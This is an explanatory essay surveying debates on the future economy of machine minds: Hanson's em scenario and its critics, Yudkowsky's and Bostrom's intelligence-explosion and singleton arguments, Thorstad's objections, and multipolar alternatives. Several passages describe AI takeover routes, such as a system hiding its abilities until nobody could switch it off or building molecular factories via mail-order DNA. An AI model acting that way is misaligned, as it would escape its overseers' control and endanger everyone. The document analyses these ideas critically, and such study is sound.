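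Ems who can no longer compete would run more slowly instead. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed the book on his blog Slate Star Codex, gives an example. If a year at normal speed costs $100, an em with $10 invested at 1% earns ten cents a year, enough to run at a thousandth of normal speed indefinitely. It would experience about one week every 19 years, so if a war broke out within a few decades, the em would experience only days before it arrived.

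Hanson also expects speed to push ems into a few very dense cities. A human takes about a tenth of a second to react, and an em at 1,000 times human speed takes a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so two such ems can talk without a noticeable delay only if their hardware is within about 15 kilometres of each other. Computers would fill about half of each city's volume, and pipes for cooling and transport would fill most of the rest. Iced water would flow in, and hot air would rise into clouds overhead. Most ems would see little of this because they would live and work in virtual reality, with pleasant surroundings and no hunger or illness. The minority who work in robot bodies would find a height of about two millimetres natural at the typical em speed.

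For his calculations, Hanson assumes that output doubles every month. A human would find this bewildering, but an em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience each month as 83 years, so its economy would seem to grow by less than 1% a year. Earlier eras each ended after seven to ten doublings, which would take seven to ten months at this rate, so Hanson expects the era to last only a year or two on the calendar. These ems would experience that as a thousand years or more. Hanson does not claim to know what would follow.

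### Whether output could double every month

The reviewers mostly accept the wage argument. Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, is the book's harshest critic, yet he writes on Econlib that the Malthusian model, in which population grows until wages reach subsistence, finally applies once minds can be copied like software. Anders Sandberg, who has also written on emulation, thinks the economic argument is fairly robust whatever em society turns out to be like, as he writes in his favourable *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He thinks it applies equally to designed AI, because capital that can turn into labour should make an economy grow radically. He mainly criticises Hanson for doing too little to show that emulation is plausible.

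Growth is likely under these assumptions, but a doubling time of one month is much harder to defend. For that figure, Hanson relies on the historical speed-ups and on how fast factories could reproduce themselves. Machine shops take one to three months to make machines equal in quantity and value to their own. One type of 3D printer can print half its own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need about five weeks.

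In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan calls these arguments "astoundingly weak". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources. He also says that people, working at human speed, would have to do any crucial task that ems did badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In a later Econlib post, he says the economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

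Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have made the same argument before farming or industry. Obstacles delayed both until people overcame them. He adds that any city or nation that removed the obstacles to an em economy might quickly dominate the rest, so the incentive to remove them would be strong. Yudkowsky, commenting on Caplan's later post, asked which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year.

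Both replies are arguments against Caplan's "never", which is as bold as any claim in the book and isn't based on a model. They give much weaker support to the figure of one month. A printer that copies its own parts still needs a supply of materials, power and chips, and the slowest of these to expand limits how fast the whole economy can grow. Past transitions suggest that people do remove bottlenecks, but not that they can do it in weeks.

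Energy is another possible limit. In an academic review quoted on Hanson's blog, the sociologist Steve Fuller objects that computers need a prohibitive amount of energy to do what brains do, so ems might use more energy than humanity does now. Hanson replies there that an em would use much less energy than a brain running at the same speed. In the book, he bases this on "reversible" computing, which avoids most of the heat that ordinary chips give off. He doubts that energy would become a limit within the era's one or two years.

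This answer depends on how much more energy-efficient an em would be than a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. A trillion ems with the efficiency of a brain, running at 1,000 times human speed, would need about 1,000 times as much energy as the world uses now. If their hardware were 1,000 times as efficient as a brain, they would need roughly what the world uses now, which seems manageable. But if energy use started at that level and doubled every month along with output, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth after little more than 13 months. Hanson's timetable therefore also requires energy use per unit of output to fall very quickly, or the era to end early.

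### What kind of people ems would be

Caplan's other main objection concerns the ems' characters. He asks why employers who can choose whom to copy would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workers with little personal life who never complain. He argues on Econlib (2016) that docile slaves earn their owners more than defiant ones, because the owners spend nothing on frightening them into obedience. In another Econlib post, he adds that copying would show employers exactly what a worker can do. They could push a few dozen copies to their limits, then threaten to torture any other copy that did worse.

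On this view, ems would be property without much inner life, and Hanson's chapters on their friendships, romances and religions would be irrelevant. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson quotes Caplan's estimate that at least 90% of the book's details would then be wrong. According to *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan later lowered this to 80%. Hanson added up Caplan's individual verdicts and got 63%, about half of which came from the assumption that ems are like robots.

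Hanson does not rule out slavery, but he sees no good reason to expect most ems to be slaves. He thinks threats of pain work only for routine physical labour, and that employers need other methods to get workers to think carefully or persuade people. He thinks ems are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not driven by fear of torture. In the book, he also points out that owning an em would bring little profit if a free one would work for barely more than its running costs.

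He looked to history for support in *The Future of Slavery*. Most slaves were captives of war, and slave populations usually shrank unless new wars replenished them, probably because raising children was too slow an investment. But ems need no childhood, so this history is less reassuring than it first appears. Caplan's selection argument also resembles one Hanson made in 1994, when he wrote that investors would seek capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". They disagree mainly over whether the most pliable people would also be the most productive. Hanson seems right about jobs that need initiative, but Caplan may well be right about routine work, and a market with many kinds of job could have room for both sorts of em.

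None of this affects the wage argument much, though it would change how the ems lived and who kept any surplus. A docile or enslaved em costs as much to run as a free one, so competition between owners would push the price of its labour down to the same level.

Alexander worries that competition would eventually remove everything that makes the ems' lives valuable. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers, then its inventor, then its chief executive, each time to raise profits. Eventually, its customers and shareholders are other automated companies. The whole economy could become like this, growing and perhaps colonising other planets without anyone to benefit. He calls this the "Ascended Economy" and attributes the idea, with some hesitation, to the philosopher Nick Land.

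Alexander thinks ems would be a step towards an economy with no people in it. The small adjustments to em minds that Hanson describes could include the effects of stimulant drugs without the damage to the body. Employers could also control the brain's reward centres, so that an em wanted only to finish its current task. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such ems and an economy without people.

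In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that human habits are more useful at work than Alexander assumes. Workers who take breaks get more done, and a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. Love and friendship help people build the relationships that careers depend on. He also points out that Alexander writes long essays in his spare time despite a demanding job, which makes him the kind of person employers would want to copy unchanged. Hanson sees no reason to think such a life has value only during leisure.

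This is a good answer for the early em era, when engineers can make only small changes to a mind. It weakens as they understand the brain better. Breaks and friendships survive in Hanson's scenario because they help people work, so they would be at risk as soon as someone found a cheaper way to get the same work done. Alexander notes that ems would speed up brain research, since scientists could run trials on thousands of identical copies and restore any they harmed. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances and accepts that it is reasonable to worry about what we would lose.

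### Humans as retirees and owners

Humans could no longer live on wages in this economy, but at the start they would own all of it. Hanson expects most of them to live comfortably on their investments, far from the em cities. If the economy doubled every month, $1,000 that grew at the same rate would be worth about $4 million after a year. He expects a larger share of income to go to wages than today, although he told Fuller that capital's share would stay high. The two forecasts may be compatible, since ems would spend most of their wages renting hardware, and that rent would go to the hardware's owners.

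Caplan objects to Hanson calling people with this much wealth "marginalized". He argues that nobody would use that word for foragers and subsistence farmers if they owned 90% of today's financial assets. He also complains that Hanson spends about 2% of the book on the people its readers care about most. Caplan expects humans to stay in charge of both business and politics as long as ems are docile.

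Hanson treats this mainly as a complaint about language and emphasis. He agrees that humans could own most of the em world for a while and direct how it spent its spare resources, but says very little would happen to them in a year or two. This understates the objection, because humans would be the only voters when the first ems appeared, and they could ban copying or tax it heavily. In 1994 Hanson argued that a ban would only move uploading to another country, and that politicians would do better to tax copies and compensate the losers. Human votes could count for less later. Hanson suggests em cities might weight votes by speed, which would give a human one thousandth of the voting power of a typical em.

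Ems might also take what humans own. Hanson's "reasonable hope" is that they would leave humans alone for the same reason workers today do not rob pensioners. Both groups rely on the same laws and banks, and an attack on one group's property would threaten everyone's. Fuller doubts this would last, since ems might come to find humans as hard to understand as we find other primates. Hanson concedes this could happen if ems changed enough.

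Caplan says that if each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in one calendar year is about 40%. That figure requires 100 generations a year. At the typical em speed Hanson assumes, a calendar year contains about 40 generations of 25 years each, which lowers the chance to 18%. After the two men debated in 2016, Hanson clarified in a comment on Econlib that he put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30% at most.

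Caplan thinks ems would be too docile to rebel, so he offers the calculation as a problem for Hanson's picture, not as his own forecast. The result also depends heavily on the rate of growth. If the economy doubled every year instead of every month, ten doublings would take a decade, and 400 generations of ems would live through it. At Caplan's 0.5% per generation, the chance that at least one generation would take the humans' property would be 87%.

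## The singleton picture, in which one agency gains control

Hanson's ems multiply, but each stays about as able as the person it copies. Extra computing power could also make a machine mind faster, larger or better designed, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, expects any of these changes to achieve more than adding workers. A hundred people usually cannot do in one year what ten people can do in ten, and no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one human scientist. Like Bostrom, he therefore asks how quickly a machine mind could improve itself, and whether it could take control of the world before anyone could stop it.

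### When improvement feeds on itself

Yudkowsky explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and these can split further atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If k is 0.9, then 100 neutrons lead to 90, then to 81, and the reaction dies out after about 1,000 neutrons in total. If k is above one, each generation is larger than the last.

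The time between generations also matters. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough alone to give the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For machine minds, k would be the number of further improvements of the same size that one improvement makes possible. If k is below one, self-improvement dies out. This could happen if ability grew only with the logarithm of the work put in. A million units of work would then give an ability of 6 (in base ten), and putting those 6 units back in would raise ability by less than three millionths. If k is slightly above one, as it seems to be for the world economy, machine minds would speed up growth gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson,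 though Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is well above one and each round takes little time, the result is an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky expects the rounds to be short, because a machine mind could rewrite its own software, or rent or steal more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. A gain of 0.1% every hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than an investment that returns a hundredfold after a year.

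### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom puts a similar idea into an equation in *Superintelligence*:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence. O is optimization power, the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, the effort each further unit of intelligence takes. At first all the effort comes from engineers, but a capable system can add its own.

The philosopher Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines Bostrom's main numerical example. In it, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so R = 1/I. Engineers supply a constant effort c, and the system supplies an effort equal to its own intelligence:

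dI/dt = (c + I) × I

While the system is weak, the engineers do nearly all the work, and its intelligence doubles every 18 months. Once the system contributes as much as the engineers do, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, again in another 4.7 and a third time in 2.7. The formula reaches infinity 18 months after the contributions become equal, and just before then the system's intelligence passes a thousand times its level at the start of those 18 months.

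Bostrom's result depends heavily on his assumption about recalcitrance. The table keeps everything else in his example the same, including the initial growth rate.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | First doubling | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15 months | over 2,000 years |

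The first doubling takes about a year in every row, so early progress would tell us little about whether an explosion was coming.

### Evidence from evolution and human science

Yudkowsky's main evidence for large returns is human evolution. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, later gains should have taken much longer. By his rough dates, our ancestors took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. He admits it is hard to say how much intelligence each step added, but thinks brain sizes, tools and signs of language suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

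He also points out that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy and is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. If evolution had found a more efficient way to think, but extra thinking was worth little, the brain should have shrunk, freeing energy for other organs. It grew instead, so better mental "software" must have made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

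One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become far stronger among our ancestors, which would hide any growing difficulty in improving it. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably became stronger, but a mutation that depends on an earlier one has no advantage until the earlier one is common. Evolution therefore has to build complex organs one step at a time, however strong the selection. Human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, which suggests to him that evolution did not make a vast number of hidden changes.

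In his view, natural selection applied fairly constant pressure from outside and produced fairly constant gains. A mind that worked on its own design would apply more pressure as it improved. He therefore expects that, before long, most systems would either stall without human help or, once they could usefully change themselves, improve faster and faster.

The fossil record is good evidence against the idea that every gain in intelligence takes exponentially more hardware or time. But it covers only the range up to human intelligence, in a lineage that we can observe only because it succeeded. Yudkowsky replies that we know of no reason why progress should become much harder just above the human level. That is reasonable, but he also accepts that improving a machine would almost certainly follow a different curve from evolving a brain. The evidence therefore makes an intelligence explosion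 more plausible but doesn't show how large the returns would be.

Yudkowsky also argues that human science makes poor use of human brains. He estimates that all human brains together perform roughly 10^26 operations per second. But most people are not scientists, and scientists have to sleep, spend years learning what others already know and explain their ideas slowly in words. Brains also combine poorly when people work together, as when Garry Kasparov won a chess match against a team of players from all over the world.

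If one person in 1,000 is a researcher, one researcher in 1,000 works on a given problem, and each gives it a quarter of their time, the total falls to 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second, which about 25,000 modern AI chips could match. Several companies had more chips than this by 2025, but none had a machine that could replace a whole field of science. So Yudkowsky may be right that the hardware is affordable, but it is not enough without much better software.

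### From a lead to lasting control

An agency may need much more than the power to destroy to take control of the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the agency may also have to be safe from attack.

When gains in intelligence speed up further gains, a small lead can become a large one. In Bostrom's example, a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. At the start, the leader is about 1.5 times as intelligent as the rival. After 17 months it is eight times as intelligent, although the lead is still six months. With exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed at about 1.5. The example assumes that the rival cannot copy the leader's discoveries in less than six months.

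A more intelligent machine would still need a way to act on the world. In Yudkowsky's example, it works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories. In 2020, the AI company DeepMind largely solved the prediction problem with AlphaFold, a specialised program, but no molecular factories followed. This suggests that the step from scientific insight to physical power is longer than his example implies. It does not rule out his route, because designing such a factory is much harder than predicting the shape of a known protein.

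An online essay, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes practical tests for any such route, including what materials it needs, whether a private individual could use it, and whether someone who controlled the machine for only a few hours could succeed. For example, a cyberattack needs only computers, while a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, attributes this to human considerations that might barely restrain a machine. Bostrom argues similarly in *Superintelligence* that governments are uncertain, divided and often satisfied with what they have, whereas a machine might try to maximise a single goal. But the American lead may not have been decisive, because the United States had few bombs at first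 and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of a large part of its territory and army.

Bostrom thinks an agency that gained control could use its better technology to stop anyone else from catching up. Its control might even last forever if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every challenge from within. He notes that cryptography could make strong central control harder.

The AI researcher Goertzel (2015) doubts that a winner would keep its original goals. A machine that insists on successors with the same identity and goals has fewer designs to choose from, so it could lose to one that accepts any powerful successor. This seems right while there are serious rivals. Once a singleton has removed them, it can improve slowly and check each successor carefully.

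### Growth before and after control changes hands

Economic statistics might show no sign of any of this beforehand. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

One agency could gain control before economic growth speeds up, because economic output measures what people produce and sell, not what an unreleased machine can do. A project that costs $100 billion a year makes up less than 0.1% of a world economy of more than $100 trillion. If its system became many times more capable within a few months, most other firms would not have time to change how they work. The system might also hide its abilities until nobody could switch it off.

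O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, plot five published scenarios for world output per person up to 2050, ranging from an intelligence explosion through modest growth to human extinction. They attribute the differences largely to whether forecasters expect machines that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person. AI researchers usually expect such machines, while most economists do not.

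Yudkowsky's view is harder to test than Hanson's growth model, because widespread automation with ordinary growth would count only against Hanson's model. This protects Yudkowsky's forecast from a common objection, but growth figures cannot support it either. A better test would be how much AI systems speed up AI research.

After a singleton took control, growth would depend on what it wanted. In the economy described earlier, machines build more machines. If each machine can build one copy of itself a year, and the owners consume three quarters of output and reinvest the rest, the economy grows by 25% a year. A singleton that wanted as many machines as possible could reinvest everything, and the economy would grow by 100% a year. One that valued wilderness or feared accidents could stop growth, and no competitor would overtake it.

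Yudkowsky expects that a singleton would expand to pursue most goals, because matter and energy are useful for almost anything. But a singleton would not necessarily replace the market. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that only enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and that the people living under it hardly notice. They could go on trading within those limits.

### What a singleton could do that competitors cannot

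Bostrom values singletons mainly because they can solve coordination problems such as arms races. If two countries each spend a fifth of their output on weapons that cancel each other out, both would be better off spending nothing, but neither can safely stop first. A singleton has no rivals, so it could spend the money on something else.

Another such problem is the multiplication of minds. Bostrom worries that evolution among competing minds could remove much of what makes life valuable, and he thinks a singleton could prevent this by changing which traits succeed. In the earlier example of the em lawyers, copying continued until there were 400,000 of them, each earning only the $2 an hour that it cost to run. A singleton could stop at 4,000, where each would earn $20 an hour, $18 more than it cost to run, and there would be no rival families of copies to undercut the limit. But the limit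 would also cut the lawyers' total pay from $800,000 an hour to $80,000, and their clients would get much less legal work done.

The largest stakes are the resources in space. *Superintelligence 8*, another set of notes from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives his estimate that the resources we could eventually reach would support at least 10^58 emulated human lives. According to the notes, a patient and careful singleton with only human intelligence could get most of these resources if nobody stood in its way.

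Competitors might waste much of this wealth. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson models colonists who spread from star to star and must decide how much of each system's resources to spend on the next ships. Those who spend the most on speed arrive first, so their descendants come to dominate the frontier, whatever the other colonists prefer. A ship travelling at 99% of the speed of light reaches a star 100 light years away in 101 years, compared with 111 years at 90%. The faster ship needs nearly five times as much energy per kilogram, even without counting the energy needed to slow down. In a race, that extra energy could be worth spending, because the first to arrive gets the star. A singleton would get the star either way, so it could send the slower ship and save the energy.

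Bostrom adds that a singleton set up before a technological breakthrough might share the gains more equally than the winner of a race to achieve the breakthrough would. This depends on its founders wanting to share, and they would no longer face any competitive pressure to do so.

### Dangers and peaceful routes

Bostrom considers a bad singleton the greatest danger, because a whole civilisation would go wrong at once. When one country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it and inspire reform by their success, and technology from elsewhere eventually reaches it. A singleton would have no neighbours to learn from. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it, but it could abandon this policy at any time.

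He also warns that some singletons would need costly extra layers of bureaucracy, and that trying to create one by force could start a war with other powers. Trying to prevent a singleton could also be dangerous.

A singleton could also form peacefully. Bostrom points to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations, and suggests that it could lead to a world government. But the trend is less clear than this suggests. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, partly because large empires broke up. States cooperate more than they used to, but they have rarely given up the power to refuse to cooperate.

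The nearest historical precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it. Walker imagines a digital version, in which a country with a superintelligent system persuades the others to give up their own. As with the Baruch Plan, the others would have to trust the leader before they could hold it to its promises. An agreement might be easier to reach before anyone knew who would win. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions agreements to share power after human-level AI arrives as one possible solution.

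Another route is a joint international project to build the first superintelligence. Goertzel quotes Bostrom's suggestion that its scientists might have to live in isolation, with one monitored channel to the outside world. Goertzel finds this elitist and cites the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who expects that whoever has guns and money will end up controlling the few people in charge. Goertzel would prefer an "AGI Nanny", a machine that temporarily protects humanity from dangerous technologies while more advanced AI develops slowly. He admits this would be a kind of police state. It would also need most of a singleton's powers, so we would have to trust it to give them up.

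### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines could reach human intelligence, but he doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow. Defenders of the idea often imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He considers growth in intelligence on this scale so unlikely in advance that only very strong evidence could make it credible.

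He expects improvements to become harder to find, as they have in other fields. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers made nine tenths of a program instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the program would run only ten times as fast. Chips are also getting closer to physical limits, as the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

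Yudkowsky's general answer is that an intelligent system would look for ways around such obstacles. A uranium pile cannot push out the rod that stops its reaction, but a machine mind could replace a slow step with a different method. This argument is convincing for software but much less so for power stations and chip factories, which take time to build by any known method.

Thorstad also argues that large increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power led to roughly linear improvement. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

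Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, however. Every 400 points of difference in chess ratings multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Better software can also more than make up for weaker hardware. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, used 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later and stronger program Deep Rybka used 2.8 billion.

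Thorstad's most specific charge is that Bostrom misread the history of computing. Bostrom based his claim of falling recalcitrance on the idea that systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that recalcitrance was rising, because between 1971 and 2014 research effort had to increase 18-fold to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years.

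He is right that the effort was not constant, but his conclusion does not follow. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each *unit* of improvement, not each doubling. The number of transistors rose about three million-fold in those 43 years, so the effort for each extra transistor fell more than 100,000-fold. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, and a system's research effort were proportional to its intelligence, these figures would still imply an explosion. Each doubling would take about 57% as long as the one before, compared with 50% in the late stages of Bostrom's example.

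But if each doubling of transistors added only a fixed amount of intelligence, the same figures would imply slowing growth. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how a machine's research ability depends on its hardware and software, and we cannot learn that from the history of chips.

Thorstad argues more convincingly against Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Bostrom suggested that a system could improve quickly by reading a vast library or moving to more hardware. Thorstad accepts that this would help, but sees no reason to think the gains would continue for long. A participant in the reading group's *Superintelligence 6* also objected that such gains happen only once and that AI projects had probably already made most of them. This objection is stronger now in the case of reading, because language models have since trained on much of the public internet.

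A singleton might not need the extreme growth that Thorstad argues against, since it only has to be far enough ahead of its rivals. He accepts that some arguments for danger from AI don't depend on an intelligence explosion. But slower growth gives rivals time to compete and people time to respond, so it seems fair to ask anyone who makes such an argument to show how more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and making money, could together lead to control of the world.

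### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Both Bostrom's equation and Thorstad's objections treat intelligence as a single number. Hanson doubts that this makes sense. He has argued on his blog that "intelligence" is a name for average ability across many mental tasks, and that it is as vague as a general quality called "betterness". In his view, nobody expects better things to cause an explosion of betterness. If each skill needs its own tools and discoveries, progress in one does little for the others, and no single project is likely to make all the discoveries. In 2008 he also warned against inventing new concepts for the distant future before they had proved useful on familiar problems.

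Goertzel agrees that "level of intelligence" is not well defined. There are many possible kinds of intelligence, and some may suit certain goals better than others. He still expects the gap between a human-level machine and a transformed world to be well under 16 years.

Goertzel also reports what is probably the best reply to Hanson, from the philosopher David Chalmers. An intelligence explosion could happen even if intelligence is a loose collection of abilities, as long as technology can keep improving some of the important ones. These are the abilities that AI research requires, such as programming and designing experiments. Other abilities, such as judging character, would not have to improve.

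Yudkowsky prefers to define intelligence by what it does, as efficient optimisation across many different areas. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite a similar definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as predicting and steering the world. None of these definitions requires a single mechanism inside the machine, but they all assume that a system can become good at many things together.

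Recent AI systems give each side some support. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test of ten broad mental abilities on which GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The models did well at mathematics and reading but badly at storing long-term memories. This unevenness fits Hanson's view. But language models learn many of their skills from the same training, and he would have more trouble explaining why so many of those skills improved together.

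Hanson's objection is strongest against the step from there to control of the world. Running factories, winning a war and governing a population all depend on local knowledge and practical experience. A machine that excelled at AI research could learn these things, but some of the learning could happen only as fast as events in the real world.

Goertzel's main complaint is that Bostrom often moves from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. Engineers will build the first powerful machines and people will teach them, so we will not be picking at random from all conceivable minds, most of which might well be indifferent to people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that engineers grow modern AI systems through training and do not choose the systems' goals directly. Goertzel is surely right that training makes some goals much more likely than others. That may be enough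 for a machine whose owners can still correct it, but a singleton's goals would have to be right from the start, because nobody could overrule it afterwards.

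## The multipolar picture, in which many machine minds compete

In a multipolar world, a machine with bad goals would face others able to resist it, whereas a singleton's goals would have to be right from the start. Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* that people might aim for a multipolar world for this reason, though one could also arise unplanned. *Superintelligence 17* calls Hanson perhaps the loudest advocate of the view that many powers are more likely than one. He thinks no single project is likely to make most of the important discoveries.

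Part of the argument that many systems are safer than one is arithmetic. Suppose each powerful system has a 10% chance of having goals that leave room for people. A single ruling system would have a 10% chance of being safe. Among 20 independent systems, two would be safe on average, and the chance of at least one is 88%. But the systems are independent only if they have different flaws. If every company trains its machines in the same way, they may all fail together, and the chance that at least one is safe stays near 10% however many there are. The safe systems would also have to be strong enough for the others to bargain with them.

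### Trade and law among machines

Machines with different abilities would have a reason to cooperate. Suppose one machine can produce ten designs or check ten in a day, and another can produce two or check eight. The stronger machine gives up one design for each check it does, while the weaker machine gives up only a quarter of a design. If the weaker machine does checks in exchange for half a design each, both gain, even though the stronger machine is better at both jobs.

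Trade of this kind needs enforced property rights and contracts. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post, Hanson argues that these familiar arrangements would coordinate ems efficiently. Ems would even have an advantage over us, because an em can agree before it is copied that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live.

Cheap copying of minds would strain other institutions. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 17* points out that many people want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy an election. If a mind can pay for a million voting copies of itself, we have to give up at least one of these principles.

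In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, the same group's notes on life in such an economy, one reader suggests treating all copies of one original as a single "citizen unit" with one vote and one budget. A unit that copied itself too often would then make only its own members poorer. Another reader objects that units devoted entirely to work and competition could take resources from the rest through force, hacking or politics, and that stopping them would require a monopoly on force, which leads back to a singleton. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since states today hold such monopolies within their borders and the world is still multipolar. But a state could protect its easygoing citizens from a harder-working foreign power only if it kept up with that power.

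### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that very capable AI must consist of minds with lasting goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. A service works with limited time and computing power, delivers its result and stops. Together the services could do anything that people can do, including developing new services, but no single system would have all these abilities.

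AI could still speed up its own progress in this picture. AI research consists of many tasks, and as AI services take over more of them, the whole industry improves faster without any system having to rewrite itself. For a large project, such as planning a city, people could ask several systems for competing plans, ask others to look for faults, and then choose. Drexler thinks this would give us most of the benefits of superintelligence without a single agent that we would have to trust.

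One objection to Drexler's proposal is that customers may prefer agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a system that acts for itself will outperform one that only advises, because it doesn't have to wait for people and can choose what to learn. By 2026, AI companies were selling general-purpose models that planned and carried out long tasks, as Branwen expected. Developers often gave these agents fixed budgets and used separate copies to check their work, much as Drexler proposed. But a single model now performs thousands of kinds of task, so capability is more concentrated than Drexler pictured.

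### What selection would favour

Competition could also change which minds exist. Bostrom writes that a population of machine minds could double in minutes and would soon fill all the available hardware. After that, it could grow only as fast as investors built more hardware. A reader of *Superintelligence 17* points out that moving into space would not remove this limit for long, because the volume that colonists can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between years 100 and 200 of expansion, that volume would grow at most eightfold, while a population that doubled every decade would grow about 1,000-fold.

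Once copying has pushed wages down to running costs, small differences in productivity determine which minds survive. Suppose an hour of hardware costs $2, and an em that sometimes daydreams about music produces $2 worth of work in that time. A rival that never daydreams gets 5% more done, so it can pay $2.10 for the same hardware. As such rivals multiply, they bid up the rent until the first em can no longer afford to run.

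*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes two ways this competition could end. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the surviving minds are conscious, but they do dull, intense work without friendship, art or play. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploaded minds hire specialised modules to do arithmetic, then to speak for them, and finally to make their personal decisions. Standard modules work together more easily, so minds that keep doing everything themselves fall behind. Eventually, nobody conscious may be left to benefit, an outcome that Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children" in *Superintelligence* and that resembles Alexander's "Ascended Economy".

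Bostrom offers these as possibilities rather than forecasts. Modules may need to fit one another so closely that a whole mind works best, and joyful eagerness may be the most productive mood. Art and humour might also survive as signals, as a peacock's tail signals that the bird is healthy enough to grow it. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this, because many such displays serve to attract mates and software can reproduce without mating. An auditor could also verify a machine's abilities by inspecting its code, which would take fewer resources than such displays.

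Bostrom argues that we should take little comfort from the fact that evolution has already produced minds that enjoy music. We would observe this even if it were extremely unlikely, since only planets where intelligent life evolved have anyone to look back on the process. The conditions that produced such minds also may not last.

Hanson is much less troubled by such a future. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who reject it to parents who disown a child. He says they may be right to do so, but should first try to see what the child enjoys and takes pride in. This is good advice about ems with unfamiliar customs, but it does not help with the mindless outsourcers, who would have no point of view to consider.

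How much would disappear also depends on who owns property. Bostrom distinguishes between minds that lose everything and minds that only own a shrinking share of a growing economy. Suppose capital earns 30% a year. One group spends a third of that on things it enjoys, so its wealth grows by 20% a year, while a rival group reinvests everything. If the first group starts with 90% of all wealth, its share changes as follows:

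| Years | First group's share of all wealth | Its wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 |
| 25 | 55% | 95 times |
| 50 | 14% | 9,100 times |
| 100 | 0.3% | 83 million times |

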